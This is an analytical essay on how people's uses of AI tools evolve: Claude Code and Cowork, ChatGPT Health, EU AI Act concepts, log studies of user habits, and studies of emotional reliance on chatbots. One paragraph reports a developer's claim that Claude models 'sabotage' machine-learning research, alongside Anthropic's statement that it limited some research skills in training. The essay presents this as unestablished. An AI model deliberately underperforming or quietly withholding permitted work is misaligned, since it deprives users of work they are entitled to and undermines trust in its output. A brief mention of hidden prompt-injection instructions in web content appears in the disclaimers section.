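Anthropic released Claude Code in early 2025 as a tool for programmers. It runs in a terminal, a window for typing commands, and can read and change files and run programs on the user's computer. Users soon had it researching holidays, making slide decks, cancelling subscriptions, recovering wedding photos from a hard drive and controlling an oven. Boris Cherny, an engineer at Anthropic, listed these uses in a post relayed by the news site 4o4-ai.

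In its product announcement, *Cowork* (2026), Anthropic writes that it expected developers to use Claude Code for coding, and that they did and "then quickly began using it for almost everything else". According to Anthropic, these uses prompted it to build Cowork. The announcement gives no figures and doesn't explain whether the company learned of these uses from logs, public posts or its own staff.

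Claude Code's name and coding interface had put off people who weren't programmers, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic changed both and kept the underlying system. On 12 January 2026 it released Cowork as a tab in its Mac app, first to subscribers paying $100 or more a month. Users choose a folder, and Claude can then read, edit and create files there, for example to turn receipt screenshots into a list of expenses. It asks before it takes any significant action. Within a month the company had extended Cowork to cheaper plans, business customers and Windows. It also added a setting for standing instructions, which programmers already kept in a text file for Claude Code. Cowork users can apply these instructions everywhere or only to one folder.

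By spring 2026, long-running tasks made up a growing share of Claude sessions, which Anthropic attributes to the rapid growth of Claude Code and Cowork. Some non-coding work stayed in Claude Code, where people were still writing blog posts and articles with requests much like those in chat and Cowork. These users evidently preferred Claude Code, although Anthropic had made it for programmers. The published figures combine Cowork with ordinary chat, so they don't show how many people moved from Claude Code to Cowork.

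Carroll and Rosson's task-artifact cycle describes this sequence well, except that Anthropic now plans for the next round. In its Cowork announcement, Anthropic says it wants to learn what users do with Cowork and encourages them to try things they don't expect to work.

### Health questions, disclaimers and limits

ChatGPT Health has a similar history. When OpenAI announced it in January 2026, the company said more than 230 million people were already asking ChatGPT about health and wellness every week. The product let them connect medical records and fitness apps in a separate space, so they no longer had to paste in test results.

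The same announcement included a disclaimer that ChatGPT Health was meant to support medical care and was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". Disclaimers let a use continue but make the user responsible for checking the result. When Anthropic invited people to experiment with Cowork, it also warned that Claude could delete files if it misread an instruction, and that attackers could hide instructions for it in web content. Each company tolerated a risky use and promoted it at the same time.

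A written restriction can also leave a use largely unchanged. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. After some news outlets reported that ChatGPT would stop answering medical questions, Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's work on health, said that neither the terms nor the model's behaviour had changed.

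Developers can also respond with technical limits, which users can't easily ignore. In July 2025, Anthropic announced weekly caps on Claude subscriptions, partly because some people were running Claude Code around the clock. The company said one user on a $200 plan had consumed tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing. It expected the caps to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers.

Developers can also change how the model responds to a request. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote in a post about what it was optimising ChatGPT for that the chatbot shouldn't answer a question such as "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" but should help the person think it through. It promised new behaviour for high-stakes personal decisions, one of several rules that developers have written to protect users' long-term interests. If the bakery owner asks whether to sell her share to her brother, ChatGPT should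 now give her questions and points to consider, where it might once have told her what to do.

Users adapt to these changes too. *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Pietro Schirano, a developer, complained that Claude models "sabotage" machine-learning research. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company doesn't degrade answers about AI research when people use the model, but that it had limited some research skills while training Claude Fable 5.2. Schirano had already built an add-on called "DoNotSabotage", which passes such work to competing models. His complaint is one user's account and doesn't establish sabotage, but it illustrates that users can't easily tell a deliberate limit built into a model from a mistake. The add-on also shows that limiting one tool may achieve little when people can connect several.

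### How does the law treat unplanned uses?

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines two terms that help describe unplanned uses. A system's "intended purpose" is the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions, as specified in instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documentation. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. This covers more than breaking the provider's rules, so a harmless use that the provider never specified could also count.

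Both concepts work well for a product with one purpose. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. The Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use, so the company has to assess the risks of the software's intended use and of foreseeable misuse, such as an employer rejecting everyone below a certain score without reading their applications.

Now suppose the bakery owner pastes five applications into ChatGPT and asks whom she should hire to run the counter. The task is the same, but OpenAI doesn't sell ChatGPT as recruitment software. If a chatbot's intended purpose is to help with anything, that includes recruitment, and the chatbot would be high-risk along with every other general assistant. If the purpose covers only the uses the provider names, the company can avoid the high-risk category by not naming recruitment, even though it knows people use the product that way.

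The Act deals with part of this problem by shifting responsibility. Someone who changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk can take on the legal duties of a provider. This makes sense for a firm that builds a recruitment service on top of a chatbot, but less so for a baker who asks a chatbot about five job applications, and the Act doesn't say whether typing one request changes a system's purpose. The developers of the underlying models have separate duties, such as documenting the model and, for the most capable ones, assessing systemic risks. Those duties depend mainly on what a model can do rather than what it is for.

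Foreseeable misuse is hard to delimit, because a developer with hundreds of millions of users can foresee that someone will ask for almost anything. Log studies narrow the category by showing which uses the companies that publish them already know about. Once OpenAI has counted how many people ask about their health each week, it can hardly argue that it did not foresee the questions. It can still argue about the intended purpose, which is one reason a phrase like "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" matters. European law on medical devices also considers the purpose that the manufacturer states.

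### Is "unplanned" a marketing story?

Developers advertise general-purpose tools as able to help with nearly anything, yet express surprise when people find unplanned uses for them. The surprise is also good publicity, because a company that releases a product based on what users were already improvising can present it as an answer to demand. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, had been calling Claude Code a "general agent" disguised as a developer tool for some time before Anthropic released Cowork. Willison (2026) explains that Claude Code can help with any computer task that someone could do by running code or typing commands, which covers almost everything, and Anthropic's engineers must have known this too.

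This objection is partly right about Claude Code. Anthropic named it for coding and aimed it at programmers, so the holiday research and wedding photos do depart from what the company advertised. But the evidence that Anthropic didn't foresee these uses is a sentence in its later announcement of the product it built in response. What the company wrote before the uses appeared would be better evidence.

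ChatGPT Health is a weaker example of a product that grew out of unplanned use. Health advice may have been unplanned when ChatGPT launched in 2022, but OpenAI was testing and promoting it months before releasing the dedicated product. It published HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations for testing models, in May 2025, and promoted GPT-5's ability to answer health questions that August.

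Whether the workplace tools count as unplanned uses depends on how narrowly we describe them. Anthropic probably didn't plan for a filtration monitor at a chemical plant, but it does sell Claude as a way to build software by describing it. The law firm assistant's letters are an even more ordinary use of Claude, though his employers hadn't planned for them.

A developer's surprise at an unplanned use is more believable when that use costs it money. Anthropic had little reason to design a $200 subscription that let one customer use tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and it moved to stop this use, which did not lead to a product launch.

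## Do individual users change their habits over months of use?

Suppose 100 people use a chatbot and 60% of their requests are simple lookups, such as a museum's opening hours. Then 100 new users join and send just as many requests, but only 30% of theirs are lookups. This composition effect lowers the overall share of lookups to 45%, although no user's habits have changed.

The average can even move in the opposite direction from the people. If the original 100 users had raised their share of lookups from 60% to 70% over the same months, the overall share would still have fallen, to 50%. We can split the change in the average into two parts:

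change = (1 − n)(L₁ − L₀) + n(N − L₀)

Here n is the newcomers' share of all requests, L₀ and L₁ are the shares of the original users' requests that are lookups before and after, and N is the same share for newcomers. The term with L₁ − L₀ comes from the original users changing their habits, and the rest is the composition effect. If the original users do more lookups, their change adds 5 percentage points and the composition effect subtracts 15. Someone who sees only the total of −10 can't work out either part.

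To separate the two, researchers have to follow the same people over time. Two large log studies from 2026 do this, using conversations from 2023 and 2024. Agents were not yet common then, and chatbots did not routinely remember earlier conversations, so the studies describe how people got used to an older kind of tool.

### The same people on Bing Copilot

Hicke and Tomlinson started with all English-language conversations on Bing Copilot from January to September 2024. The data didn't mark anyone's first conversation, so they removed everyone who had used the chatbot before April and assumed most of the remaining people were new. They then drew one sample of about 1,000 conversations from each day to track the whole population, and another with the full histories of 11,905 people.

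The sample included about 250 people who were active on one day, 250 who were active on two days, and so on up to 50 days or more. This provided enough frequent users to study separately, whereas most people in a random sample would have been users who came once or twice.

Across the population, use changed a great deal in six months. Simple lookups fell from 62.4% of tasks in the first ten days to 49.2% in the last ten. Requests to generate text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%, and requests to find a website fell from 5.3% to 1.7%. These changes could mean that people were learning to use the chatbot for more than search.

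The researchers compared the first quarter of each person's active days with the last and found that individuals had barely changed. Their messages became 6–10% more complex, measured by sentence length, which is about one extra word for someone whose sentences average 12 words. The share of tasks they completed rose by at most 2%. The corresponding changes across the population were about three times larger, and the differences between light and heavy users were about ten times larger.

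Some habits of individual users changed in the opposite direction from the population trend. The average number of messages per conversation rose about 1.5-fold across the population but fell among people who were active on 11 to 25 days. Image creation became more common across the population but less common over time among people who were active on more than ten days.

Most of the difference comes from newcomers, which is the same composition effect as in the example above. Hicke and Tomlinson took people who were active on only one to four days, who make up much of the population, and grouped them by when they first appeared. Those who arrived later already behaved the way the population was moving towards.

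Heavy users, who went on to use Bing Copilot on 26 days or more, wrote longer sentences and completed more tasks even in their early conversations. Their completion rate was 19 percentage points higher than that of light users for summaries and 15 points higher for translation. Most of the gap was there before they had practised much, so practice is unlikely to be the main cause.

People brought 10–30% fewer kinds of tasks and subjects in the last quarter of their active days than in the first. The heaviest users also did less open-ended browsing and made less small talk, though small talk was rare to begin with. This looks like novelty wearing off, with people trying things like a poem or a holiday plan in the first week and then keeping the two or three uses they find useful.

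The same analysis of WildChat, the public dataset of volunteers' conversations, gave a different result. Light and moderate users tried more kinds of task over time, and heavy users showed no significant change. The Bing Copilot data is better evidence on this point because Microsoft could identify people by their logins and cookies. In WildChat, the researchers had to treat each scrambled internet address as a person, so someone who switched from home to office wifi could count as two people.

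The Bing Copilot result has limits too. The researchers sorted conversations into nine kinds of task and thirty subjects, and these categories can miss changes that matter to the user. If the bakery owner went from writing to her flour supplier to writing a buyout offer to her brother, both letters could count as text generation and professional writing. The study also covers at most six months and only one chatbot. People reached it through a search engine, so they may have kept treating it as one.

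### How quickly do people settle on a way of asking?

People can keep the same prompting style while bringing new tasks, so it helps to measure style and tasks separately. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) does this for 139,535 WildChat sessions from 7,955 users between April 2023 and May 2024. WildChat users are probably not typical, but few other public datasets let researchers follow people for months.

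They looked only at the first message of each session, and only if it asked for a piece of work. An existing dataset had split these messages into parts. If the bakery owner types "Hi, could you please translate this email into Italian? Thanks", the task is to translate the email into Italian. The phrasing is the rest, "Hi, could you please … ? Thanks", which she could use for any other task.

The researchers turned each part into an embedding, the same kind of number string that Clio uses to group conversations. They then calculated the cosine distance between pairs of embeddings:

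d(a, b) = 1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, a and b. If two texts are identical, the angle is 0, the cosine is 1 and the distance is 0. The distance grows as the texts become less alike.

The researchers measured each new session's average distance from the user's last few sessions and its distance from the most similar earlier one. Both distances fell as people gained experience, for both tasks and phrasings. When the researchers shuffled the order of each person's sessions, the decline from one session to the next almost disappeared. People were therefore becoming more consistent over time, not just accumulating more sessions to compare.

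They also counted how many different kinds of task and phrasing each person had used. A new one counted as a new kind if its distance from everything the person had done before was above a threshold, usually 0.125. For 2,032 regular users with at least ten sessions spread over at least 15 days, the averages closely followed two curves, where *i* is the number of sessions so far:

kinds of task ≈ 0.645*i* + 0.898

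kinds of phrasing ≈ 1.004 ln(*i* + 0.768) + 0.450

The formulas give about four kinds of task and two phrasings after five sessions, and about 14 kinds of task but only three or four phrasings after 20 sessions. People added roughly two new kinds of task every three sessions for as long as the researchers could follow them, but settled on a handful of phrasings within about five sessions. Other thresholds between 0.075 and 0.175 gave the same pattern.

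Some of this difference may arise because there are far more things to ask for than ways to say "please write", so phrasings were likely to resemble each other more. A change of subject can also count as a new kind of task, even if the person is doing the same sort of work. But it is harder to explain this way how quickly phrasings settled. After 15 to 20 sessions, the distance to the nearest earlier phrasing had shrunk to 20–30% of its starting value, while the distance for tasks had fallen much less.

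Different users' phrasings did not become more alike over time. The average distance between them stayed at about 0.156, compared with 0.08 to 0.11 between one user's successive sessions. We would expect that distance to shrink if experience taught everyone the best way to write a prompt. Users seem instead to have kept whatever worked well enough early on.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that this happens because chatbots give a plausible answer to almost any prompt. Someone who gets a mediocre summary may assume that the chatbot can't do better, and so have no reason to try different wording. Mackay found a similar pattern with email software at MIT, where people customised most when they first joined.

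### Does early wording shape later use?

Regular users tended to keep using the words they had used in their first five sessions. Those who wrote "please" early on used it in 29% of their later sessions, while the others used it in 2.5%. The researchers tested 13 words and phrases, including "can you", "help" and "I". Each was between 5.7 and 49.4 times more common later among people who had used it early. The letter "b" and the comma, tested for comparison, were only a little over twice as common.

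Some people may simply be polite, of course, and say "please" to everyone. The researchers tried to account for this with a regression model that gives each user a baseline tendency to use a word. Early use still had a strong association with later use, and for "please" it multiplied the odds by 79. I don't think this settles the matter, because

 a model of this kind assumes that a person's baseline is unrelated to whether they used the word in the first five sessions. Polite people are more likely to say "please" both early and late, so the model can mistake a lasting trait for an effect of early use. Zhu and colleagues themselves say that their data can't establish causes.

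People whose early phrasings varied more kept using the chatbot for longer. Each increase of 0.01 in the average distance between someone's first few phrasings went with about 5–6% more days of use. Variety may help people find out what the chatbot can do, which gives them a reason to come back. Or people with many different tasks may both vary their wording more and have more reasons to return. The second explanation is quite plausible, because the same study found that people word their messages differently for different tasks, most distinctively when they want emotional support or company.

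Users can depart from settled habits when the tool changes. WildChat added GPT-4 alongside GPT-3.5 in October 2023, and 246 people used each model for more than three sessions. Their last few phrasings with GPT-3.5 were mostly very similar, but their first phrasings with GPT-4 differed from these by about 0.1 to 0.2, roughly as much as a new user's early attempts differ from one another.

These people chose to try GPT-4 and may have brought it harder tasks that needed different wording. The researchers also didn't compare them with similar people who stayed on GPT-3.5. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that early habits are permanent, especially since developers now replace their models every few months.

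### Are experienced users better at using AI?

Newer evidence seems to point the other way. In its March report *Learning curves*, Anthropic (2026) compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with everyone else, using conversations from 5 to 12 February 2026. The longer-standing users were 7 percentage points more likely to use Claude for work. They worked through drafts with Claude more often and were much less likely to use it in a "directive" way, handing over a whole task with little further input.

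Claude also labelled their conversations as achieving what the user wanted about 5 percentage points more often. Some of this difference was because they brought different tasks. When the researchers compared people doing the same narrow task, such as valuing a particular company, the gap shrank to about 3 points. It was about 4 points after they also accounted for the model, the country and the type of use.

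Anthropic suggests that people may be learning by doing, but it also offers selection and survivorship as possible explanations. Claude's early users may have been different from the start (they were often programmers, for example). People who get poor results may also leave, so only the more successful ones remain to be counted six months later.

Survivorship alone could produce a gap of this size. Suppose 100 people sign up. Half succeed in 80% of their conversations and half in 60%, so the average is 70%. Over the next six months, half of the less successful group stop using the tool. The remaining 75 people average 73.3%, although none of them has improved. A new group of 100 similar people would average 70%, so the experienced users would appear to be 3.3 percentage points better.

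Comparing people on the same task doesn't solve this problem, because people who keep using the tool may have been better at that task all along. The Bing Copilot results make this more likely, since heavy users had an advantage from the start and individuals improved very little. But Bing Copilot was a different product with older models, and people may well have more to learn about Claude in 2026.

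The success label is another weakness. Hicke and Tomlinson found that a similar label partly measured how concrete a request was. If experienced users state their tasks more clearly, a model may rate their conversations as more successful even if the answers are no more useful to them.

Anthropic's figures show how new users can change the overall share of personal use. People who had signed up a year earlier used Claude for personal purposes in 38% of their conversations, compared with 44% for the newest users. The personal share across all users rose from 35% to 42% between November 2025 and February 2026, and Anthropic links part of this rise to a wave of more casual users who signed up around February. The tasks with the newest users included writing haikus and checking sports scores, while those with the longest-standing users included AI research and startup fundraising. In its June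 report, Anthropic (2026) again found that its early users were highly technical and its most recent ones brought tasks from lower-paid occupations.

### What can we learn from ChatGPT's cohorts?

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues got closer to measuring individual change because they grouped ChatGPT users into cohorts by sign-up date and followed each cohort over time. New users can't join an older cohort, so they don't affect its average. Messages per person rose over time in every cohort, and the earliest users still sent the most. Most of the growth in non-work messages also happened within existing cohorts.

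Cohort data is better evidence of change than a total for all users, but a cohort's average can shift even if no individual's habits do. Suppose two people join in the same month. One sends ten work messages a week and the other sends ten personal ones. A year later, the first still sends ten work messages, but the second sends thirty personal ones. The cohort's non-work share has risen from 50% to 75%, though both people still use ChatGPT for the same purposes. The share can also rise if people who mainly use it for work leave or move to an account their employer pays for.

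Differences between cohorts can also make it misleading to compare new and old users at a single moment. Later cohorts in the ChatGPT study had a slightly larger share of non-work messages than earlier ones. Suppose that people who joined in 2023 went from 50% non-work messages to 70%, while people who joined in 2025 started at 75%. A survey in 2025 would find that long-standing users send a larger share of work messages than new users, even though their own share had fallen since they joined. Anthropic's figures of 38% and 44% come from a single week, so they don't show which way individual Claude users are moving.

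The effects of experience are also hard to separate from those of product changes. By its sixth month, a cohort has had six months of practice, but its members have also all received the same new models and features. OpenAI attributes the growth within cohorts to both better models and people discovering new uses. Messages per user seem to have jumped in about March or April 2025, which suggests that product releases mattered. Researchers can check by comparing cohorts, since a product change is the likelier cause if use jumps on the same date in all of them, and experience is likelier if use jumps after the same number of months in each.

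### Studies with data from 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) contains the most recent large dataset that follows people from signup. It covers a 0.1% sample of accounts opened between mid-October 2025 and the start of May 2026, and tracks their activity to the end of May. Six months after signing up, people were sending 50% more messages a day than at the start. They had also tried twice as many kinds of task, out of the 53 that OpenAI's classifier recognises.

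The second figure is less impressive than it sounds because it is cumulative and can never fall. If someone asks for a limerick once in November and never again, it still counts in May. The figure is therefore consistent with the narrowing on Bing Copilot. Suppose the bakery owner uses ChatGPT for six kinds of task in her first month and five in each later month, one of them new each time. After seven months she has tried twelve kinds, twice as many as in her first month, even though she does fewer kinds per month than she did at the start.

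The increase in messages probably reflects a real change in how much people use ChatGPT. But only accounts opened by the end of November 2025 could have reached six months by the end of the study, so this result comes only from people who joined within about six weeks of each other. OpenAI also doesn't say how it handled people who had stopped using ChatGPT by then. If it left them out, the average would rise for the same reason as in the survivorship example.

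Other recent data mostly describe populations rather than individual users. *AI in the Enterprise* found that the share of Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat prompts asking for information fell by 5% between June and September 2025. This resembles the earlier decline in lookups on Bing Copilot and could have the same cause, since the researchers drew a new sample each week. They also note that people may be looking up as much as before while using the tool more for everything else.

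Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025) found that the average ChatGPT user spent 17 minutes a day in the app in November 2025, about 6% more than in March. The average for Google's Gemini rose about 120%, to 11 minutes. Epoch AI thinks individuals are probably using chatbots more intensely than before but describes the evidence as limited.

Surveys can cover habits that don't appear in logs, but they need to keep the same participants. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) reports a move from generating first ideas towards research, checking and routine work across three survey waves. The share of people who used AI for creative work rose from 23.8% to 52.8%, then fell to 30.4%. These percentages would fit groups of 21, 36 and 23 people. With groups that small, a few people joining or leaving could produce much of the change.

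There is less evidence about how habits change when people use agents. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) examines Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work, and finds that a growing share of users delegate tasks that would take an experienced person more than a day. Individual users may have changed their habits, but the agents also became able to do longer tasks, and new users may have brought bigger projects.

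### How do these findings fit together?

The studies measure different things, so their findings conflict less than they seem to. Someone can send more messages each month and keep bringing new tasks while sticking to a few broad kinds of work and phrasing requests the same way. The bakery owner might use the AI to write to a new supplier in May, draft a job advertisement in June and reply to a bad review in July. Zhu and colleagues would probably count three new tasks, while Hicke and Tomlinson would see three more cases of text generation. If she began all three requests with "Hi, could you please", her phrasing would not have changed.

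Evidence from 2023 and 2024 suggests that people settle into a way of asking within a few sessions, and that the broad kinds of work they bring change little over the following months. People who keep using the tools do seem to use them more over time, although better models probably account for some of that increase.

The averages may still hide large changes in individuals. Suppose 50 people go from 40% personal use to 60%, and another 50 go from 60% to 40%. All 100 have changed their habits, but the average stays at 50%. Hicke and Tomlinson acknowledge that their method would miss this, because they tested whether people moved in the same direction on average. They could look at how widely individual changes vary, but they would have to allow for chance. If someone has only four conversations in a quarter, their personal share rises by 25 points when just one of the four is about a personal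 problem instead of something else.

Some changes in habit are hard to see in usage logs. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) gives the example of someone who keeps using AI every day but goes from writing first drafts alone to asking the AI for them. Another person might start checking answers they used to accept. Both would report using AI as often as before. The paper is theoretical and doesn't measure how common such changes are, but it identifies a real gap in studies that count messages and topics.

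People also move between products. Anthropic found that coding was shifting from Claude's chat website to Claude Code and other tools that use its API. OpenAI's figures for early 2026 leave out Codex, which OpenAI thinks is probably drawing technical work away from ChatGPT. A programmer who now does all their coding with an agent would appear in the chat logs to have lost interest in programming.

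Memory also makes phrasing harder to interpret, because the chatbot may now supply information that the user used to type. To distinguish this effect from a settled habit, researchers would need to know what the chatbot had stored about the user when each message was sent. Neither of the 2026 trajectory studies had that information.

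## Does practical use turn into emotional reliance?

One hypothesis is that people come to a general-purpose AI tool for practical tasks, drift into using it for support or company, and end up relying on it emotionally because of that exposure. The bakery owner may be an example. She signed up for ChatGPT to translate supplier emails, and by autumn she was writing to it about her brother most evenings. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) makes a detailed case for this hypothesis. It compares the process to a friendship at work, where two people collaborate until one mentions something personal and gets a warm reply.

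The hypothesis combines three claims that need separate evidence. Drift means people who came for help with tasks start to talk about their feelings. A preference shift means good experiences with the AI make them want its support more and other people's support less. Reliance means they find it hard to do without the AI, or see less of other people because of it. Any of these could happen without the others. The bakery owner, for example, might complain about her brother while drafting a letter to him and still prefer to talk to a friend.

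People who look for an AI companion from the start are a different case. Someone who joins Character.AI, a site where users chat with invented characters, probably already wants company, so a strong attachment a year later doesn't show that practical use created it. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because it reduced contact with other people. About a quarter of those who answered again had stopped using chatbots. Even on Character.AI, practical use and companionship can overlap. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), nearly half of the users who did not name companionship as their main purpose still described the chatbot in terms such as "friend". This is not very surprising on a site full of characters, and it doesn't show what happens to people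 who use ChatGPT for spreadsheets.

### How common is affective use?

Affective use means using an AI for emotional support, company or personal advice. It makes up a small share of conversations on Claude, as it does on ChatGPT. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) started with about 4.5 million conversations, excluded those in which people were writing stories or other content, and identified 131,484, or 2.9%, as affective. Most of these involved coaching or advice on dealing with other people. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations.

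The share of conversations that count as emotional use depends on the definition. A later Anthropic analysis of a million conversations found that about 6% asked for personal advice, according to the University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice*. But that figure includes questions about careers and money. Only 12% of the advice conversations, or about 0.7% of the total, were about relationships.

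Far more people have tried affective use than these shares suggest. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 UK adults, conducted before a trial. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most had used a general-purpose tool such as ChatGPT, and few had used an AI designed for companionship.

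Heavy users seem to differ from other users. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) used automatic classifiers to analyze more than 3 million conversations from late 2024, before agents were common. Each classifier used a language model to answer one question about a conversation, such as whether the chatbot had called the user by a pet name. The study compared randomly chosen users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode with "power users", who were among the mode's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. Power users' conversations contained more emotional cues of every kind, and a small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of these cues. In a survey with 4,076 responses, power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, but this was a minority view in both groups.

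These power users used voice heavily, so they may have little in common with someone who types programming questions all day. In a separate sample, most emotional cues were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text. The comparison also can't show whether heavy use made people more emotional with ChatGPT or people who wanted to talk about their feelings used it more.

Anthropic found that long coaching or counselling conversations with Claude occasionally turned into companionship, which the user had not come for. This hints at a drift toward emotional reliance, but these users had started with personal problems rather than practical tasks. Anthropic also did not follow users from one conversation to the next, so it could not check whether people who used Claude for practical tasks came to rely on it emotionally over months.

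### Do people drift from tasks to feelings?

Many people who rely on a chatbot for emotional support say they did not set out to. Most participants in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) had first used one for work, study, planning or looking things up. The change was so gradual that many didn't notice it at the time. Participants also reported that other kinds of emotional support were often unavailable, which may have contributed to their reliance as much as anything the chatbot did.

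*Digital Companionship* (2025) reports more mixed results from interviews with a broader group of users. Thirteen of the 15 ChatGPT users treated it as a productivity tool or personal assistant, and about a third had found some emotional use for it. One father began by asking about his son's medical problems and later confided in ChatGPT about coping with them. Others kept their distance because they worried about becoming dependent.

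Practical use of a chatbot can turn into emotional reliance, but that reliance can also end. One participant in *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026) started with requests such as a cookie recipe and ended up using several chatbots for emotional support. Another used a therapeutic chat every day for six months to analyse social interactions, then felt no further need for it. Studies that recruit people who currently depend on a chatbot will miss most of those who stopped.

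This selection problem is worse in online forums. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) analysed 1,506 posts from a Reddit forum of the same name, which is devoted to relationships with AI and has more than 27,000 members. The posts suggest that many of these relationships began by accident, during use for something else. But a forum for people with AI partners can't show how many practical users become attached.

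Most people who are attached to a chatbot could have started with practical tasks even if practical use rarely leads to attachment. Suppose a million people start using a chatbot for practical tasks and one in 1,000 becomes attached to it. Another 1,000 people go looking for a companion, and half of them become attached. Two thirds of the 1,500 attached people can then truthfully say that they only came for help with their work. Some people may also say this because they like to describe the start of a relationship as an accident.

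Chat histories are better evidence because they don't depend on memory. *Bowling with ChatGPT* labelled each exchange in 300 people's donated histories by whether the user treated ChatGPT as an assistant, an adviser or a companion. The share of active participants who had at least one companion exchange in a given month rose from about 40% in May 2024 to nearly 70% by mid-2025. The companion share of the average participant's exchanges rose much less, from 5.7% to 9.1%.

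The "at least one" figure can rise just because people use ChatGPT more. If one exchange in 50 is companion use, someone with 20 exchanges a month has a 33% chance of having at least one that month, and someone with 60 has a 70% chance. The companion label also covers a lot of play. Roleplay made up 43% of companion conversations, compared with 24% for mental health.

ChatGPT itself changed over the same period. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, with much better voice features, and participants treated ChatGPT as a companion in 35% of spoken exchanges but only 14% of others. The share of ChatGPT's messages that sounded human, for example by expressing gladness or sympathy, rose from about 30% to 60%, while the share of users' messages that treated it as human stayed between 20% and 30%. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) found posts about therapy and emotional attachment on Reddit's main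 ChatGPT forum as early as March 2023, but they became far more common after GPT-4o's release. This timing points more towards the product than towards months of practical use as the cause.

Drift therefore happens to some people, but it is still unclear how often it happens or whether practical use causes it.

### Do personal conversations change whom people turn to?

The evidence is stronger on what happens once people talk to an AI about their lives, because researchers can randomly assign them to do so. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Some got a personal prompt each day, such as reflecting on what they were grateful for. Others got a non-personal one,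 such as how historical events shaped modern technology, and the rest could talk about anything. The researchers also randomly assigned people to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice.

Shi and colleagues asked participants at the start and end of the study whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. They report that in the personal group, preference for humans fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. In the group that could talk about anything, preference for humans fell by 5.4% and preference for AI rose by 9.5%. Preferences in the non-personal group barely changed.

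This is good evidence that personal conversations with ordinary ChatGPT can change whom people say they would turn to. It also counts against the strongest form of the hypothesis, because a month of impersonal conversation had almost no such effect. It was not quite a fair test, though, because a set question about history gives people far fewer reasons to mention their own lives than a difficult letter to a brother does. The people who chose their own topics were more like ordinary users, and some of them presumably chose personal ones.

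Preferring an AI was also different from depending on it. Fang and colleagues measured emotional dependence by asking people whether they felt distressed when apart from the chatbot and whether they felt they needed it. For the same amount of daily use, people given personal prompts were slightly less dependent than people who chose their own topics (by 0.06 on a scale from 1 to 5), but slightly lonelier (by 0.03 on a scale from 1 to 4).

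The trial's most worrying results are only correlations. Participants who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier at the end, spent less time with other people and were more dependent on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants decided how long to talk, and someone having a bad month might well talk for longer. Longer use was more strongly associated with dependence in the non-personal group than among people who chose their own topics, so people may become dependent on a chatbot without confiding in it. Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly across all participants, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, and the researchers note that holidays or the season could explain the changes.

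For *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) assigned 89 adults to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi in July and August 2024, before agents were common. They asked them to use it for emotional and social purposes for at least ten minutes a day. A comparison group of 60 used AI and the internet as they normally would. After five weeks, feelings of attachment to AI had risen by 61% in the first group and 28% in the comparison group. The 95% confidence interval for the difference of 33 percentage points runs from 2 to 64, so the true effect could be tiny or very large.

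Dependence on AI rose no more in the emotional-use group than in the other group, although one participant cried when saying goodbye to ChatGPT. Participants in the emotional-use group became more comfortable asking an AI for help with stress, health and personal problems, but not more comfortable seeking companionship from it.

A year later, 114 of the 149 participants answered another survey. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) found no remaining difference between the two groups in dependence, problematic use, loneliness or the wish to use AI for company, after correcting for the number of tests. Five weeks of emotional use had either no lasting effect or one too small to detect in a group of this size.

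Suh and colleagues found that people who used AI to manage their feelings were more likely to report problematic use, meaning use that is hard to control and interferes with the rest of life. Problematic use correlated more strongly with emotional use (0.69) than with how often people used AI (0.44). The same pattern held for people who had given practical reasons for using AI a year earlier. The researchers suggest that the risk comes from drifting towards emotional use, but they measured emotional use only once, at the same time as problematic use. The questionnaire they adapted also counts turning to ChatGPT to relieve anxiety as a sign of problematic use, and this overlap probably explains some of the correlation. Only seven of the 114 participants scored above the middle of the problematic use scale.

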